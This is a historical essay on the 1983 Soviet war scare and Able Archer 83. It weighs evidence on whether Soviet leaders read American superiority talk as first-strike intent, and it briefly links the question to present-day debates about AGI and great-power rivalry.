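# The 1983 Soviet War Scare and the Reading of Superiority Talk as First-Strike Intent

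## The events of 1983 and the question they raise

During the 1983 Soviet war scare, late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders and intelligence officers warned, first in private and then in the newspapers, that the United States might be preparing a surprise nuclear attack. By most accounts, the fear peaked during Able Archer 83, an exercise of November 7–11, 1983, in which NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The United States was not preparing such an attack, and the exercise ended without incident. Historians dispute whether Soviet leaders believed their own warnings and, if they did, whether they were convinced by what American officials said about military strength or by the weapons the United States was buying at the time.

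### Some terms from nuclear strategy

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, for instance by hitting bombers while they are still parked at their base. It depends on counterforce targeting, which means aiming at weapons and command posts rather than cities. A first strike is a bad choice if the other side has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. A missile submarine hidden at sea gives a country that ability even if its airfields are destroyed. Strategists use the term mutual vulnerability when both sides can retaliate and neither can shield itself. Moscow and Washington could both be destroyed, so neither government gains by firing first.

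By the early 1980s each side suspected the other of trying to escape this condition. In a March 1983 speech, which the Los Angeles Times printed as *Address on Defense and National Security*, Ronald Reagan told Americans that the Soviet Union had enough accurate weapons to destroy virtually all American missiles on the ground. Soviet planners worried that the United States could do the same to Soviet missiles.

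A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, an accurate mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe. In 1979 NATO governments decided to respond by deploying American missiles in Europe from late 1983, unless negotiators first agreed to remove the Soviet ones. By Reagan's count, the Soviets had 1,300 warheads in this class by March 1983 and the Americans still had none. Washington therefore saw the deployment as catching up, while Moscow saw it as a new threat a few minutes' flight from Soviet territory.

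### From détente to the missile deployments

During the 1970s the superpowers settled into détente, a relaxation of tension that rested on arms-control treaties and summit meetings. *ABLE ARCHER at 35*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that Soviet leaders valued the predictability and equal standing détente gave them and saw its end as ominous. Americans blamed its end on Soviet adventures in Africa and the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. American policy began to change under President Carter, as the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer points out in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), and the change accelerated after Reagan took office in January 1981. That year the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, concluded in a forecast of world trends that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War.

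In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers in a speech that their main task was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. This was the start of RYAN, a long search by Soviet-bloc spies for signs of attack. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, published the text of the speech from Ukrainian KGB files.

Andropov succeeded Leonid Brezhnev as Soviet leader in November 1982 and held the post until he died in February 1984. The historian Simon Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Andropov called for better relations in his eulogy for Brezhnev and told the American delegation to the funeral he wanted an "active and businesslike dialogue."

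Reagan had by then told the British Parliament that freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the ash-heap of history. On March 8, 1983, he went further and called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to evangelical clergy in Florida opposing a proposed freeze on nuclear weapons. The full speech, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, is less warlike than that phrase. Reagan also said that bombs and rockets would never decide the struggle and repeated an offer to halve strategic ballistic missiles. Secretary of State George Shultz later wrote that no one had planned the speech through any careful process, and that Soviet leaders were no doubt offended.

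Fifteen days later Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight. In the announcement he said, "We seek neither military superiority nor political advantage," as quoted in The Eagle (2007), a US Army publication. Andropov replied within four days. His advisers had urged restraint, Fischer writes, but he accused Reagan of inventing new plans to unleash a nuclear war in the hope of winning it, and he told the Soviet public that the world was on the verge of nuclear catastrophe. No Soviet leader had spoken to the nation that way since 1953. Missile defenses can look like part of an attack because a country that strikes first needs to stop only the few missiles that survive its strike. American planning papers about prevailing in a nuclear war did nothing to ease Soviet suspicion.

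In April and May the US Pacific Fleet sent forty ships into the northwest Pacific for its largest exercise there to date. Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over Zeleny, a small Soviet-held island in the Kurils. Moscow protested, Washington rejected the protest, and Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any aircraft that crossed the border again. The air defense command went on alert for the spring and summer, and some of its senior officers lost their posts.

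Soviet air defenses were in this state when Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul, strayed over the Kamchatka Peninsula in the early hours of September 1. Soviet crews tracked it for more than an hour as it left Soviet airspace and re-entered over Sakhalin Island. The order to shoot came as the airliner was about to leave for the second time. The pilot of a Su-15 interceptor fired two missiles and brought it down, probably in international airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

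The White House learned of the shootdown within hours from American and Japanese intercepts, and Shultz denounced it as deliberate mass murder, but Air Force intelligence disagreed. American agencies eventually concluded that the Soviets had probably not known the plane was civilian, but the official position never changed. Reagan used the shootdown to press Congress for defense money, including funds for the new MX missile. Moscow did not acknowledge the incident until September 6. Three days later Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, insisted at a two-hour press conference that the airliner had been on a spying mission.

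Fischer calls Ogarkov's performance a cover-up. Yet the Defense Ministry and the KGB gave the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, much the same story in a secret memorandum. They described a planned American provocation, meant either to collect data on Soviet air defenses or, if the Soviets shot the plane down, to discredit the Soviet Union internationally. So on this occasion at least, the leadership was hearing in private what it was telling the public. At the end of September, Andropov declared that if anyone had illusions about the Reagan administration, recent events had dispelled them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, took this to mean that the Politburo had given up on any agreement with Reagan.

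In March, Reagan had complained about a Cuban-built airfield on the Caribbean island of Grenada. In October, a Communist-led coup there ended in the execution of the prime minister, Maurice Bishop. Reagan decided on October 22 to invade, on the ground that roughly a thousand American medical students needed rescue, and troops landed on October 25. Miles writes that many in the East began to question their assumptions about American restraint. The invasion may also have confused Soviet intelligence. Analysts noticed a surge of coded messages between London and Washington and suspected that the allies were coordinating an attack. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the British were in fact complaining that no one had consulted them about Grenada, a Commonwealth country. The institute dates the surge to mid-October, though, which is early for a dispute over a landing on the 25th.

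Able Archer 83 followed, an annual command-post exercise for headquarters and communications with few or no troops in the field. It closed a months-long series of NATO maneuvers called Autumn Forge, which had included an airlift of 19,000 soldiers from the United States. In its script, which resembled current events, proxy wars in the Middle East led to a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then to a chemical attack on West Germany. NATO answered with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe and, when these failed to stop the advance, with an all-out attack. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, Moscow cabled its stations on the night of November 8 or 9 with a false report that American forces in Europe had gone on alert. How Soviet forces behaved that week is disputed, but some nuclear units did raise their readiness.

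On November 19 Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defense minister, complained in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment for aggression. The first new American missiles, Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles, arrived in Western Europe that month. Andropov had already warned the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the Soviet Union would respond by aiming more missiles at his country. By the autumn he was governing from a hospital bed. The KGB's orders stayed in force after his death, and in September 1984 the agency's chairman was still telling officers that the most important thing was not to miss a real threat of nuclear strike.

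### The memory of June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, and caught the Red Army unprepared. Stalin had received detailed and timely warnings from spies and open sources, but he gave them the most benign interpretation. He assumed that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking and would not fight on two fronts at once, and German deception encouraged these assumptions. He also distrusted agents' reports, since an enemy could plant them, and preferred indirect signs that he thought no one could fake. His chief of military intelligence proposed watching the price of mutton in occupied Europe, because an army bound for a Russian winter would need sheepskin coats, and the slaughter would flood the market with cheap meat. But Hitler expected to win by autumn and made no preparations for winter.

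Fischer argues that Stalin's successors drew the opposite lesson and chose to assume the worst. The war with Germany was the formative political experience of Andropov and Brezhnev's generation. Stalin had also blamed his intelligence services for the disaster of 1941, so the KGB had a reputation to repair. Younger officers knew 1941 only as history, which may be why some of them relayed Moscow's urgency while privately doubting the threat. The National Security Archive (2013) cites a Czechoslovak intelligence officer, a CIA source, who described his KGB counterparts' obsession with the parallel between 1941 and 1983 as almost visceral.

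The memory of 1941 reached the army as well. General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff recalled that in the 1983 exercise Zapad ("West") Soviet forces practiced, for the first time since the Second World War, what to do on learning that an enemy had decided on a surprise attack. They rehearsed a pre-emptive strike. None of this proves that 1941 caused the alarm of 1983. Fischer calls the link to RYAN plausible but unprovable, and the government also used the memory for its own purposes. It broadcast Stalin's 1941 speech to departing troops in the same months when, on Fischer's reading, it was preparing the public to give up promised gains in living standards for defense.

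### Boast, coercion or attack

American officials found the Soviet fear hard to believe. They knew they were not planning an attack, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had a two-to-one military advantage over NATO, according to Just Security's *The 1983 “War Scare” and its Relevance for Strategic Competition Today*. In March 1984 Reagan asked Arthur Hartman, his ambassador in Moscow, whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or whether it was all propaganda. The National Security Archive has found no record of the answer.

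A government can fear a rival without expecting it to attack. Superiority here means a military lead large enough to use for coercion or attack. When a state's officials talk about having or wanting such a lead, a rival can hear a boast aimed at voters and allies, a plan to coerce it into concessions by threat without fighting, or first-strike intent. First-strike intent is a plan or willingness to attack first, not just the ability to do so, and only a rival that hears it has a reason to consider firing first. Which of these did Soviet leaders hear in 1983, and did Reagan's language, the new missiles, SDI, the ships and aircraft off the Soviet coast, or the memory of 1941 lead them to that reading?

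People cite the case in debates on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, because some Americans describe AGI as a route to lasting dominance over rivals. If Soviet leaders did mistake talk of superiority for a plan to attack, Chinese leaders might now make the same mistake about American talk of dominance through AGI.

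There are Soviet statements to support each reading of American superiority talk. In early 1981, according to Fischer, the Politburo still hoped that Reagan's rhetoric was a campaign plank and that he would become more realistic. That July Andropov described coercion when he told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one, and that they wanted superiority in order to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without a war. By October 1983 Ustinov was telling the Warsaw Pact's defense ministers that the new missiles were part of a strategy to reach superiority and conduct a nuclear first strike.

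The dates don't quite support reading these remarks as a slide from complacency into dread, since Andropov had set the KGB looking for a nuclear strike two months before he talked to Mielke about checkmate. Ustinov's audience also matters, because he was addressing allies at a meeting called to discuss the American missiles and had every reason to portray them as a threat. The checkmate conversation itself has been read in different ways. The National Security Archive treats it as a sign that Andropov thought a Western attack at least possible, while Miles takes it as evidence that Andropov believed American leaders understood the risks of nuclear war. The plain sense favors Miles, although Andropov did add, "Maybe I am wrong."

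Some of what Andropov said fits none of the readings. In June 1983 he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that war might come through miscalculation rather than evil, a fear that requires no belief in an American plan. In January, before the evil empire speech and SDI, he had admitted to the Warsaw Pact's leaders that he found it difficult to tell blackmail from "a genuine readiness to take the final step."

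## Three readings of the Soviet alarm

Historians disagree about what the Soviet warnings of 1983 meant. Some take them at face value and hold that the leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack. Others think the leaders feared that the United States would get so far ahead in weapons that it could dictate terms without using them. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that the alarm was mostly for show, meant to keep the new missiles out of Western Europe and to rally people at home.

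A frightened government can also exploit its fear, so few writers hold any of these views in a pure form. The choice among them still matters, because the Soviets mistook superiority talk for first-strike intent in 1983 only if the first view is right.

### Fear of a surprise attack

The main official argument that the Soviet fear was real is still a February 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a panel that advises the White House on intelligence. The report stayed secret until 2015. In January 1989 Leonard Perroots, an American general about to retire as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had sent a letter about Able Archer to the head of the CIA and several others, and one copy went to the board. Perroots was intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise and had advised against raising American readiness when some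 Soviet aircraft went on alert. What he learned afterwards made him uneasy about how little he had known. The board spent a year on the matter, read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials.

The State Department's editorial note on the affair reprints long passages of the PFIAB report, which offers three possible explanations for Soviet actions. The Soviets might have been running a propaganda campaign to frighten Washington out of its missile plans, they might have been caught up in a power struggle inside the Kremlin, or they might have believed that the United States was planning a first strike. The board favored the third explanation. In a passage that Miles quotes, it found that key Soviet leaders genuinely believed the Americans were pursuing decisive military superiority, which "might prompt a sudden nuclear missile attack on the USSR." On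 this account, as Soviet leaders saw the balance turning against them, they also saw a growing chance that Washington would use its lead to attack, perhaps under cover of a routine exercise.

*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists many of the signs on which the board relied. Soviet officials told their East European allies that the world was on the brink of war. Factories switched from making tractors to tanks. The army stopped helping with the harvest, a step it had last taken before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. At closed meetings across the country, party members heard a letter from Andropov declaring that the motherland was truly in danger and that relations with the United States had no chance of improving. The switch to tanks and the army's absence from the harvest are hard to explain as propaganda, but a government that wanted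 its people to accept sacrifices might have sent the same letter.

The board was less sure about Able Archer itself than its admirers sometimes suggest. It had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger." But it wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack, and it admitted that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It most firmly criticized American analysts for the "especially grave error" of assuming that because they knew the United States would not start a war, the Kremlin knew it too. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, later conceded part of this point in an interview published by the National Security Archive, saying that the line between a realistic exercise and preparations for an attack is "sometimes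 quite blurred."

Much of what the board knew about Soviet thinking came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. Moscow became suspicious of him, recalled him in 1985 and interrogated him, and British intelligence smuggled him out that July. American agencies received his full report in October under the title "KGB Response to Soviet Leadership Concern over US Nuclear Attack." According to Gordievsky, the Kremlin believed the United States was gaining a strategic advantage and would therefore turn to nuclear weapons much earlier in a crisis than previously expected. Soviet leaders also worried that Washington might strike without a crisis, probably during an exercise, after mobilizing for only seven to ten days.

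Gordievsky's general record is good. The British debriefed him some 150 times and took 6,000 pages of notes, and Fischer, the CIA historian, reported that they found no significant inaccuracies. Gordievsky brought KGB papers with him, and documents from Bulgarian, Czech and East German files have since confirmed that RYAN existed. The National Security Archive notes that the Czechoslovak officer who described the KGB's obsession with 1941 partly corroborated his reporting.

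Gordievsky is a much weaker witness to the events of November 1983. Perroots, who found his reporting chilling, recorded that Gordievsky never believed in the threat himself, knew nothing of the military alert, and suspected that the whole campaign might be "some kind of internal political ploy." His evidence about the exercise rests on a cable of November 8 or 9 that reported an American alert. Miles notes that no copy has been found in any archive and that KGB officers then in Washington do not remember receiving one. None of the papers Gordievsky smuggled out connects RYAN with Able Archer. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, dismissed his claims as "self-serving falsifications" and said the army would never have briefed a KGB officer on such matters. Akhromeyev was unlikely to be generous to a defector, but his second remark is plausible. The historian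 Mark Kramer suggests, more kindly, that KGB stations passed on the rumors that surround any nuclear exercise, as they had to, and Gordievsky misread them. Gordievsky told the journalist Ben Macintyre that the exercise was a sign of mounting paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern." He can be trusted on what KGB headquarters asked of its officers, but he knew only at second hand what the Politburo believed.

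Andropov's own words should count for more, and the fullest record of them in 1983 is Harriman's account of their 80-minute talk at the party's Central Committee headquarters on June 2. Andropov opened by saying there were "indeed grounds for alarm" and alluded to nuclear war four times in a short statement. He said that awareness of the danger ought to make statesmen in both countries show restraint, but he saw none in the Reagan administration, which he thought might be moving toward a dangerous "red line." Harriman thought Andropov's worry about miscalculation was real.

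The National Security Archive published the notes as first-hand evidence of Soviet concern about an American threat. Miles cites the same conversation for the opposite case, stressing that Andropov called accidental war the "common foe" of Moscow and Washington. Both uses are reasonable, but getting from a fear of miscalculation to a fear of surprise attack requires the further assumption that a leader who thinks the other side reckless will be quicker to see an attack in an unusual exercise. Andropov was also sending a message. Harriman came as a private citizen, but he brought an interpreter from the State Department, and Shultz had asked him beforehand to "size up" the new Soviet leader, so Andropov could count on Washington hearing what he said.

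The British government, which had Gordievsky's reports first, took the Soviet fear seriously. *War Scare*, a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, reprints letters in which Nate Jones, then in charge of the archive's freedom-of-information work, cites papers from Britain's Ministry of Defence. By March 1984 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British cabinet, had reviewed the episode, and some officers saw "an unprecedented Soviet reaction." Margaret Thatcher told her ministers to consider how to remove the danger that the Soviet Union would misjudge Western intentions and overreact. In Washington, however, according to Jones and colleagues, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote a skeptical account to discourage the British, and some American officials suspected the Foreign Office of using the affair to make Reagan soften his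 language and delay the missiles.

### Fear of losing without a war

The coercion reading starts from Andropov's remark to Mielke in July 1981 about checkmate without a war. The Stasi (1981), the East German security service that Mielke ran, kept a highly confidential note of the meeting. It began with 75 minutes of private talk between the two men, and Andropov had no Western public to impress. Miles quotes his supporting argument that the Americans "are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them." On this reading, a country with that much to lose would rather win by pressure.

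This is good evidence of what he thought in the summer of 1981, before SDI and two years before the Pershing II was deployed. Even then he was hedging. Unredacted (2014) reports that in the same month he asked the Stasi's sources for an assessment of "NATO's preparations for war." Intelligence chiefs routinely ask for such assessments, but he would have needed this one less if he had been wholly convinced by his own chess metaphor.

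Other sources from the time suggest the same worry about the balance of power. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, wrote in January 1984 that the Soviet leadership was "not overly nervous about the immediate prospect of armed confrontation," but he thought it was very nervous about the next five to ten years, when the military balance might shift decisively. Papers that Miles found in East German and Czechoslovak archives have a similar emphasis. They include an early assessment that Reagan was aiming for strategic superiority and a Czechoslovak forecast that he would "seize the strategic initiative" and put the Warsaw Pact on the defensive.

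Miles and Kramer mainly try to show that nobody in the Kremlin expected an attack that November. The Politburo minutes that Kramer went through do not suggest that its members thought they had just escaped a nuclear war. On November 15, four days after Able Archer ended, the Politburo talked only about domestic business. On November 24 it turned to the economy. Its foreign worry that day was that East Germany's leaders might resent Moscow's improving relations with West Germany, and it decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft to stray across the border.

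The National Security Archive objects that historians do not have the minutes of every meeting and that the important conversations took place at Andropov's hospital bed. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits, and that most of the advisers he would have summoned either later denied any scare or were colleagues of people who did. He also points out that in a real crisis, after the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner, the Politburo held an emergency session the next day without Andropov. I think this is enough to settle the narrow question of whether Soviet leaders feared an attack during the exercise. It has less bearing on the year as a whole, since a leader could expect no attack in November and still dread one after the Pershings were ready.

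Soviet officials answered questions about 1983 for years afterwards, many in interviews for the Pentagon or a British television documentary. According to Miles and the National Security Archive, they agreed about the exercise but differed about the mood.

| Official | Position in 1983 | Later testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Chernyaev | Senior analyst, party's International Department | "We can rule out that there was real fear of a nuclear attack" |
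| Georgy Kornienko | First deputy foreign minister | Able Archer never came to his attention |
| Sergei Akhromeyev | First deputy chief, General Staff | Nobody thought war imminent, but Autumn Forge and Reforger were the most dangerous exercises |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on nuclear doctrine, General Staff | "Frightening situations," but no immediate threat; the KGB may have overstated the tension |
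| Gelii Batenin | General Staff officer under Akhromeyev | The tensest period since 1962, though he felt no fear of imminent war |
| Vitaly Kataev | Adviser on defense industry, Central Committee | "A crisis period, a pre-wartime period," with night shifts so that someone was always on duty |

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders saw the United States as a threat but never envisioned another Pearl Harbor, and that Reagan had raised fears of an accidental war. The historian Raymond Garthoff reports that Gorbachev, a member of the Politburo in 1983, never heard of an alarm over Able Archer. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, thought the shooting down of the Korean airliner was the most dangerous moment of the decade.

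Retired officials have reasons to remember themselves as calm, and Danilevich's criticism of the KGB seems to reflect an old rivalry. But these men had different careers and grudges, and even Kataev, the most pessimistic of them, described a country preparing for a possible war rather than expecting an imminent strike.

Miles also cites the night of September 26, when a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, dismissed it as a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Miles argues that commanders who lived in fear of a surprise attack would have challenged him. But the General Staff may have distrusted the satellite system, which was only a year old. Miles partly grants this when he remarks that Soviet policymakers had little confidence in their own technology.

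This case shows what Soviet leaders did not expect more clearly than it shows what they did. Andropov's remark and many worried papers about the balance suggest a fear of coercion, but hardly anyone in the later interviews describes serious worry about American blackmail. Miles also writes that the Warsaw Pact's defense ministers discussed Western superiority at their November 1983 meeting without considering that NATO might strike first. That is hard to reconcile with Ustinov's warning to the same ministers a month earlier. Unless he was only exaggerating for his allies, fear of superiority had merged with fear of attack by that autumn, at least in the Defense Ministry.

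### Alarm as theater

In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint Special National Intelligence Estimate that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger" of an imminent clash with the United States. The agencies judged Moscow's talk of war to be propaganda, aimed mainly at discrediting American policy and stirring up peace movements abroad. A second estimate in August repeated this judgment almost word for word.

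The analysts reached their conclusion by taking the Soviet actions one at a time and finding a military or political purpose sufficient to explain each. The busier schedule of exercises fitted long-term plans. During Able Archer, Moscow had raised readiness only in selected air units, so they reasoned that it could not have thought an attack possible. The KGB's orders to look for signs of a first strike were harder to explain, and the analysts attributed them to Soviet war propaganda that had "reverberated" in the security bureaucracies. This explanation has the order of events backwards, or nearly so, because Andropov had given those instructions in May 1981, well before the war talk of 1983.

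There is direct evidence that Soviet leaders used the issue. At a Politburo meeting on August 4, 1983, according to the National Security Archive, Andropov called for using "all the levers" that might sway NATO's governments and parliaments against the missiles. In May, the US Information Agency had reported Soviet press stories about "horrendous plans" in the Pentagon for a protracted nuclear war. John McMahon, the acting director of the CIA, wrote in February 1984 that Andropov had an interest in the appearance of tension as long as the Americans seemed to be causing it, and that Soviet leaders had used such tension to mobilize their people before.

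Private warnings could be part of the same effort. In October 1983 a *Pravda* columnist told Matlock over lunch that many Soviet citizens were asking whether war was imminent and that the leadership was convinced Reagan meant to bring its system down. Matlock thought he was delivering messages that "someone in the regime" wanted Washington to hear. Reagan was inclined to discount all of it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021), a short version of Miles's argument, quotes Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser in 1983, recalling that the president saw the reports from Gordievsky as part of a Soviet "war-scare" campaign. According to the full memorandum, in the State Department's note, Reagan reasoned that the Soviets were either paranoid in ways Americans could not let bother them or faking fear to sway Americans, which deserved even less attention. Reagan sounded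 more worried in his diary entry for November 18, 1983.

The alarm may also have been meant for a domestic audience. Analysts who drafted a reply to Perroots's letter suggested that Andropov had won the army's support for his bid to succeed Brezhnev by promising more money for military industry, modernization and civil defense. By exaggerating the Western threat, the KGB would have helped him keep that promise. The Defense Intelligence Agency also thought the Soviet measures came mainly from instability in the leadership. Yet even the analysts who drafted the reply, which defends the 1984 estimate, no longer believed that the alarm was only for show. Their draft also attributes the heightened concern to a fear among some Soviet leaders that the West might use its new missiles in Europe for a surprise attack.

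Fritz Ermarth, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, wrote the 1984 estimate and always stood by it. He argued mainly that the CIA had "many military cook books," meaning Soviet plans and procedures for going to war, and so could tell real preparations from Soviets who were "just rattling their pots and pans." He told The Week, for *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, that hindsight makes it easy to second-guess the agency and that talk of a world moving closer to conflict is greatly overstated. Robert Gates, who as the CIA's deputy director for intelligence had asked Ermarth to write the estimate, came to disagree with him. Gates did not think the Soviets had been "crying wolf," although he allowed that they might not have believed an attack was imminent. He told The Week that playing down their fears was a major intelligence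 failure.

The cookbook argument is strongest as evidence that the Soviet military was not preparing to attack. It is weaker evidence that Soviet leaders were not afraid, since a frightened leader may order few preparations for fear of provoking an attack. The PFIAB report raises a related objection to the 1984 analysts' method. The board accepted that reasonable people could disagree with the 1984 conclusions, and that its own criticism drew on information nobody had at the time. But it objected that the analysts had admitted they did not know how the Politburo reached decisions, and had not closely studied how the Soviets saw NATO's exercises, yet wrote as though the matter were settled. The board wanted them to present rival explanations side by side, with the consequences of being wrong about each.

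The two documents also contradict each other less than their tone suggests. The estimate denies that Soviet leaders thought war was imminent in 1984, while the board says they thought the chance of an American first strike was growing. Both could be true, and Matlock comes close to saying so in his memorandum.

Much of the Soviet alarm was also secret, which is hard to explain if it was only propaganda. Moscow marked its 1983 instructions on RYAN "strictly personal" and had each station chief keep them in a special file. The leadership might have deceived its own spies to make the propaganda convincing, or a faction might have deceived the leadership, as Gordievsky roughly suspected. Both are possible, but they require an elaborate plot, and it is simpler to suppose that someone important was worried.

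### Positions in between

Fischer is hard to place in any one camp. In a classified article that the National Security Archive summarizes, he called the Soviet fears "exaggerated" but "scarcely insane" and thought RYAN was "for real," but he acknowledged that nothing from the Kremlin itself corroborated a fear of imminent war. According to Miles, Fischer later argued that the 1984 estimate played down how much aggressive American maneuvers had frightened Soviet leaders, though he still denies that Able Archer nearly led to war. Dmitry Adamsky, who writes on Soviet intelligence, called his chapter on the subject "Not Crying Wolf." Miles counts him both among the scholars who have used East European archives and reached cautious conclusions and among those who cite Able Archer as evidence about deterrence.

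Gordon Barrass, who had studied the affair as a member of the Joint Intelligence Committee, says in his reply to Jones that many Soviet citizens were scared and some feared the worst. But Andropov, Ustinov, the General Staff and military intelligence knew the realities of nuclear war and did not expect a first strike during Able Archer. An American surprise attack would have begun with Pershing II missiles, which had not yet arrived. This is a strong argument about the timing, but it also implies that the same men had more to worry about from December, when the first Pershings became operational.

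Barrass and Jones disagree most sharply over Rainer Rupp, East Germany's spy at NATO headquarters, who had told his handlers that NATO was not preparing for war. Jones quotes a 2015 interview in which Rupp said that the Soviets were "completely convinced" the exercise was cover for a real strike. Barrass would be very skeptical of that claim. In the article that set off their exchange, he had proposed that historians prefer what people said at the time to what they said later. That rule discounts Rupp's 2015 recollection, but it also somewhat weakens the calm testimony of the Soviet generals, on which Barrass's side relies a good deal. It leaves Andropov's conversations with Mielke and Harriman as the best available evidence.

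Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account of Able Archer and praises it as nuclear history at its best. He also takes it as a warning about reading another country's politics through American archives, since even a high-level American assessment can be wrong. He then raises two questions that the article leaves open. The first is how much "kindling" had piled up by 1983 that a different spark might have lit. Miles's later book suggests there was less than the article implies, because it describes leaders who were talking behind the scenes and wanted better relations. The second is how strong a "match" Able Archer was, given that NATO held a similar exercise every year and the Warsaw Pact knew the script. If Soviet officers doubted the satellite warning Petrov received in September because they thought an attack politically unlikely, that incident is a better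 test of stability than the exercise. The quiet outcome in November is therefore weak evidence that the Soviet leadership was not afraid.

### What each camp has read

People who believe the Soviets feared a surprise attack rely largely on Western intelligence. The PFIAB interviewed Americans and Britons. Miles writes that all but one of the documents in Jones's published collection come from the West, and the link between RYAN and Able Archer in the public record comes from Gordievsky, whose account several books retell. The secret material may be stronger. The British committee's fullest report is still closed, and censors have blacked out parts of the PFIAB report that deal with Soviet nuclear preparations. Jones expects the missing passages to be alarming, while Barrass, who has seen much of the British material, expects nothing that would change his mind.

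Scholars who doubt there was a near miss have East German and Czechoslovak files, some Soviet party records, memoirs and interviews. Miles observes that the scholars who use the most Eastern sources reject a near miss most firmly. That is a fair point against anyone who works only from American papers, but the Eastern files have gaps where they matter most, because the KGB's archives have never been generally open. The KGB also did not always trust its allies, so a lack of alarm in East Berlin does not prove that Moscow was calm.

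The memoirs' silence about Able Archer is harder to judge. The National Security Archive argues that Soviet officers knew the exercise as part of Autumn Forge, so Akhromeyev could forget Able Archer while remembering Autumn Forge as dangerous. He may well have done so, but the name was known in the Warsaw Pact, since a 1981 East German army report cited by Miles has "Able Archer 81" in its title.

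Until Moscow opens those archives, the argument depends on four questions of fact. The first is what American officials said about fighting a nuclear war, and whether an attentive reader in Moscow could have found a plan to start one in their words. The second is whether the new missiles and SDI could have disarmed the Soviet Union, or looked as if they soon would. Coercion requires only a lead, but a surprise attack requires a lead large enough to survive retaliation. The third is whether RYAN was an alarm that increased the leaders' fears, a research project that nobody yet trusted, or a repetition of propaganda. The fourth is how far Soviet forces went in November 1983, on whose orders, and why they stood down when they did.

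## What American officials said about prevailing in a nuclear war

American talk of prevailing in a nuclear war came from secret presidential directives, newspaper leaks about them, public speeches, and articles by strategists outside the government. The directives bound the Pentagon, but few people had clearance to read them. Soviet diplomats could buy the magazines that published the strategists' articles, though those articles had no official force.

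| Text | Date | How much outsiders could read at the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Victory Is Possible," by Colin Gray and Keith Payne | 1980 | All of it |
| Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), Carter | July 1980 | Main points, through leaks that August |
| National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), Reagan | October 1981 | The aim of prevailing, through a leak in August 1982 |
| Defense Guidance, Weinberger | March 1982 | Many passages word for word, through leaks from May 1982 |
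| NSDD-32, Reagan | May 1982 | Secret when signed |
| "Ash heap" speech, Reagan | June 1982 | All of it |
| NSDD-75, Reagan | January 1983 | Secret when signed |
| "Evil empire" speech, Reagan | March 1983 | All of it |

### What the authors meant by "prevail"

Reagan's officials inherited most of the idea of prevailing in a nuclear war from Carter's. The existing American war plan offered a president mainly enormous attacks. Richard Nixon had asked for smaller ones in 1974, but in 1977 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, found most of the resulting options "massive in both direct and collateral damage." According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), Brzezinski argued that all-out war became more likely if it was the only kind of nuclear war the United States could fight.

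Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, commissioned a review of targeting, and its 1978 report concluded that the Soviets had a "concept of victory, even in nuclear war." According to the report, they expected to survive one with forces able to dominate the world afterwards. If Soviet leaders thought this, a threat to their cities might not deter them, because they might accept losing the cities in order to win. The United States would also have to threaten what they needed to win, such as missiles, armies and command posts. Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance doubted this and thought the threat to the Soviet population was what deterred Moscow, but Brown disagreed.

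PD-59 reflects Brown's side of the argument. Carter (1980), in *Presidential Directive/NSC-59*, wrote that any adversary should recognize that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory on any plausible definition of victory." If deterrence failed, the United States had to be "capable of fighting successfully," so that the enemy would fail to achieve his war aims and Washington could bargain to end the war on acceptable terms. Carter wanted to deny the Soviets a victory without claiming that the United States would win.

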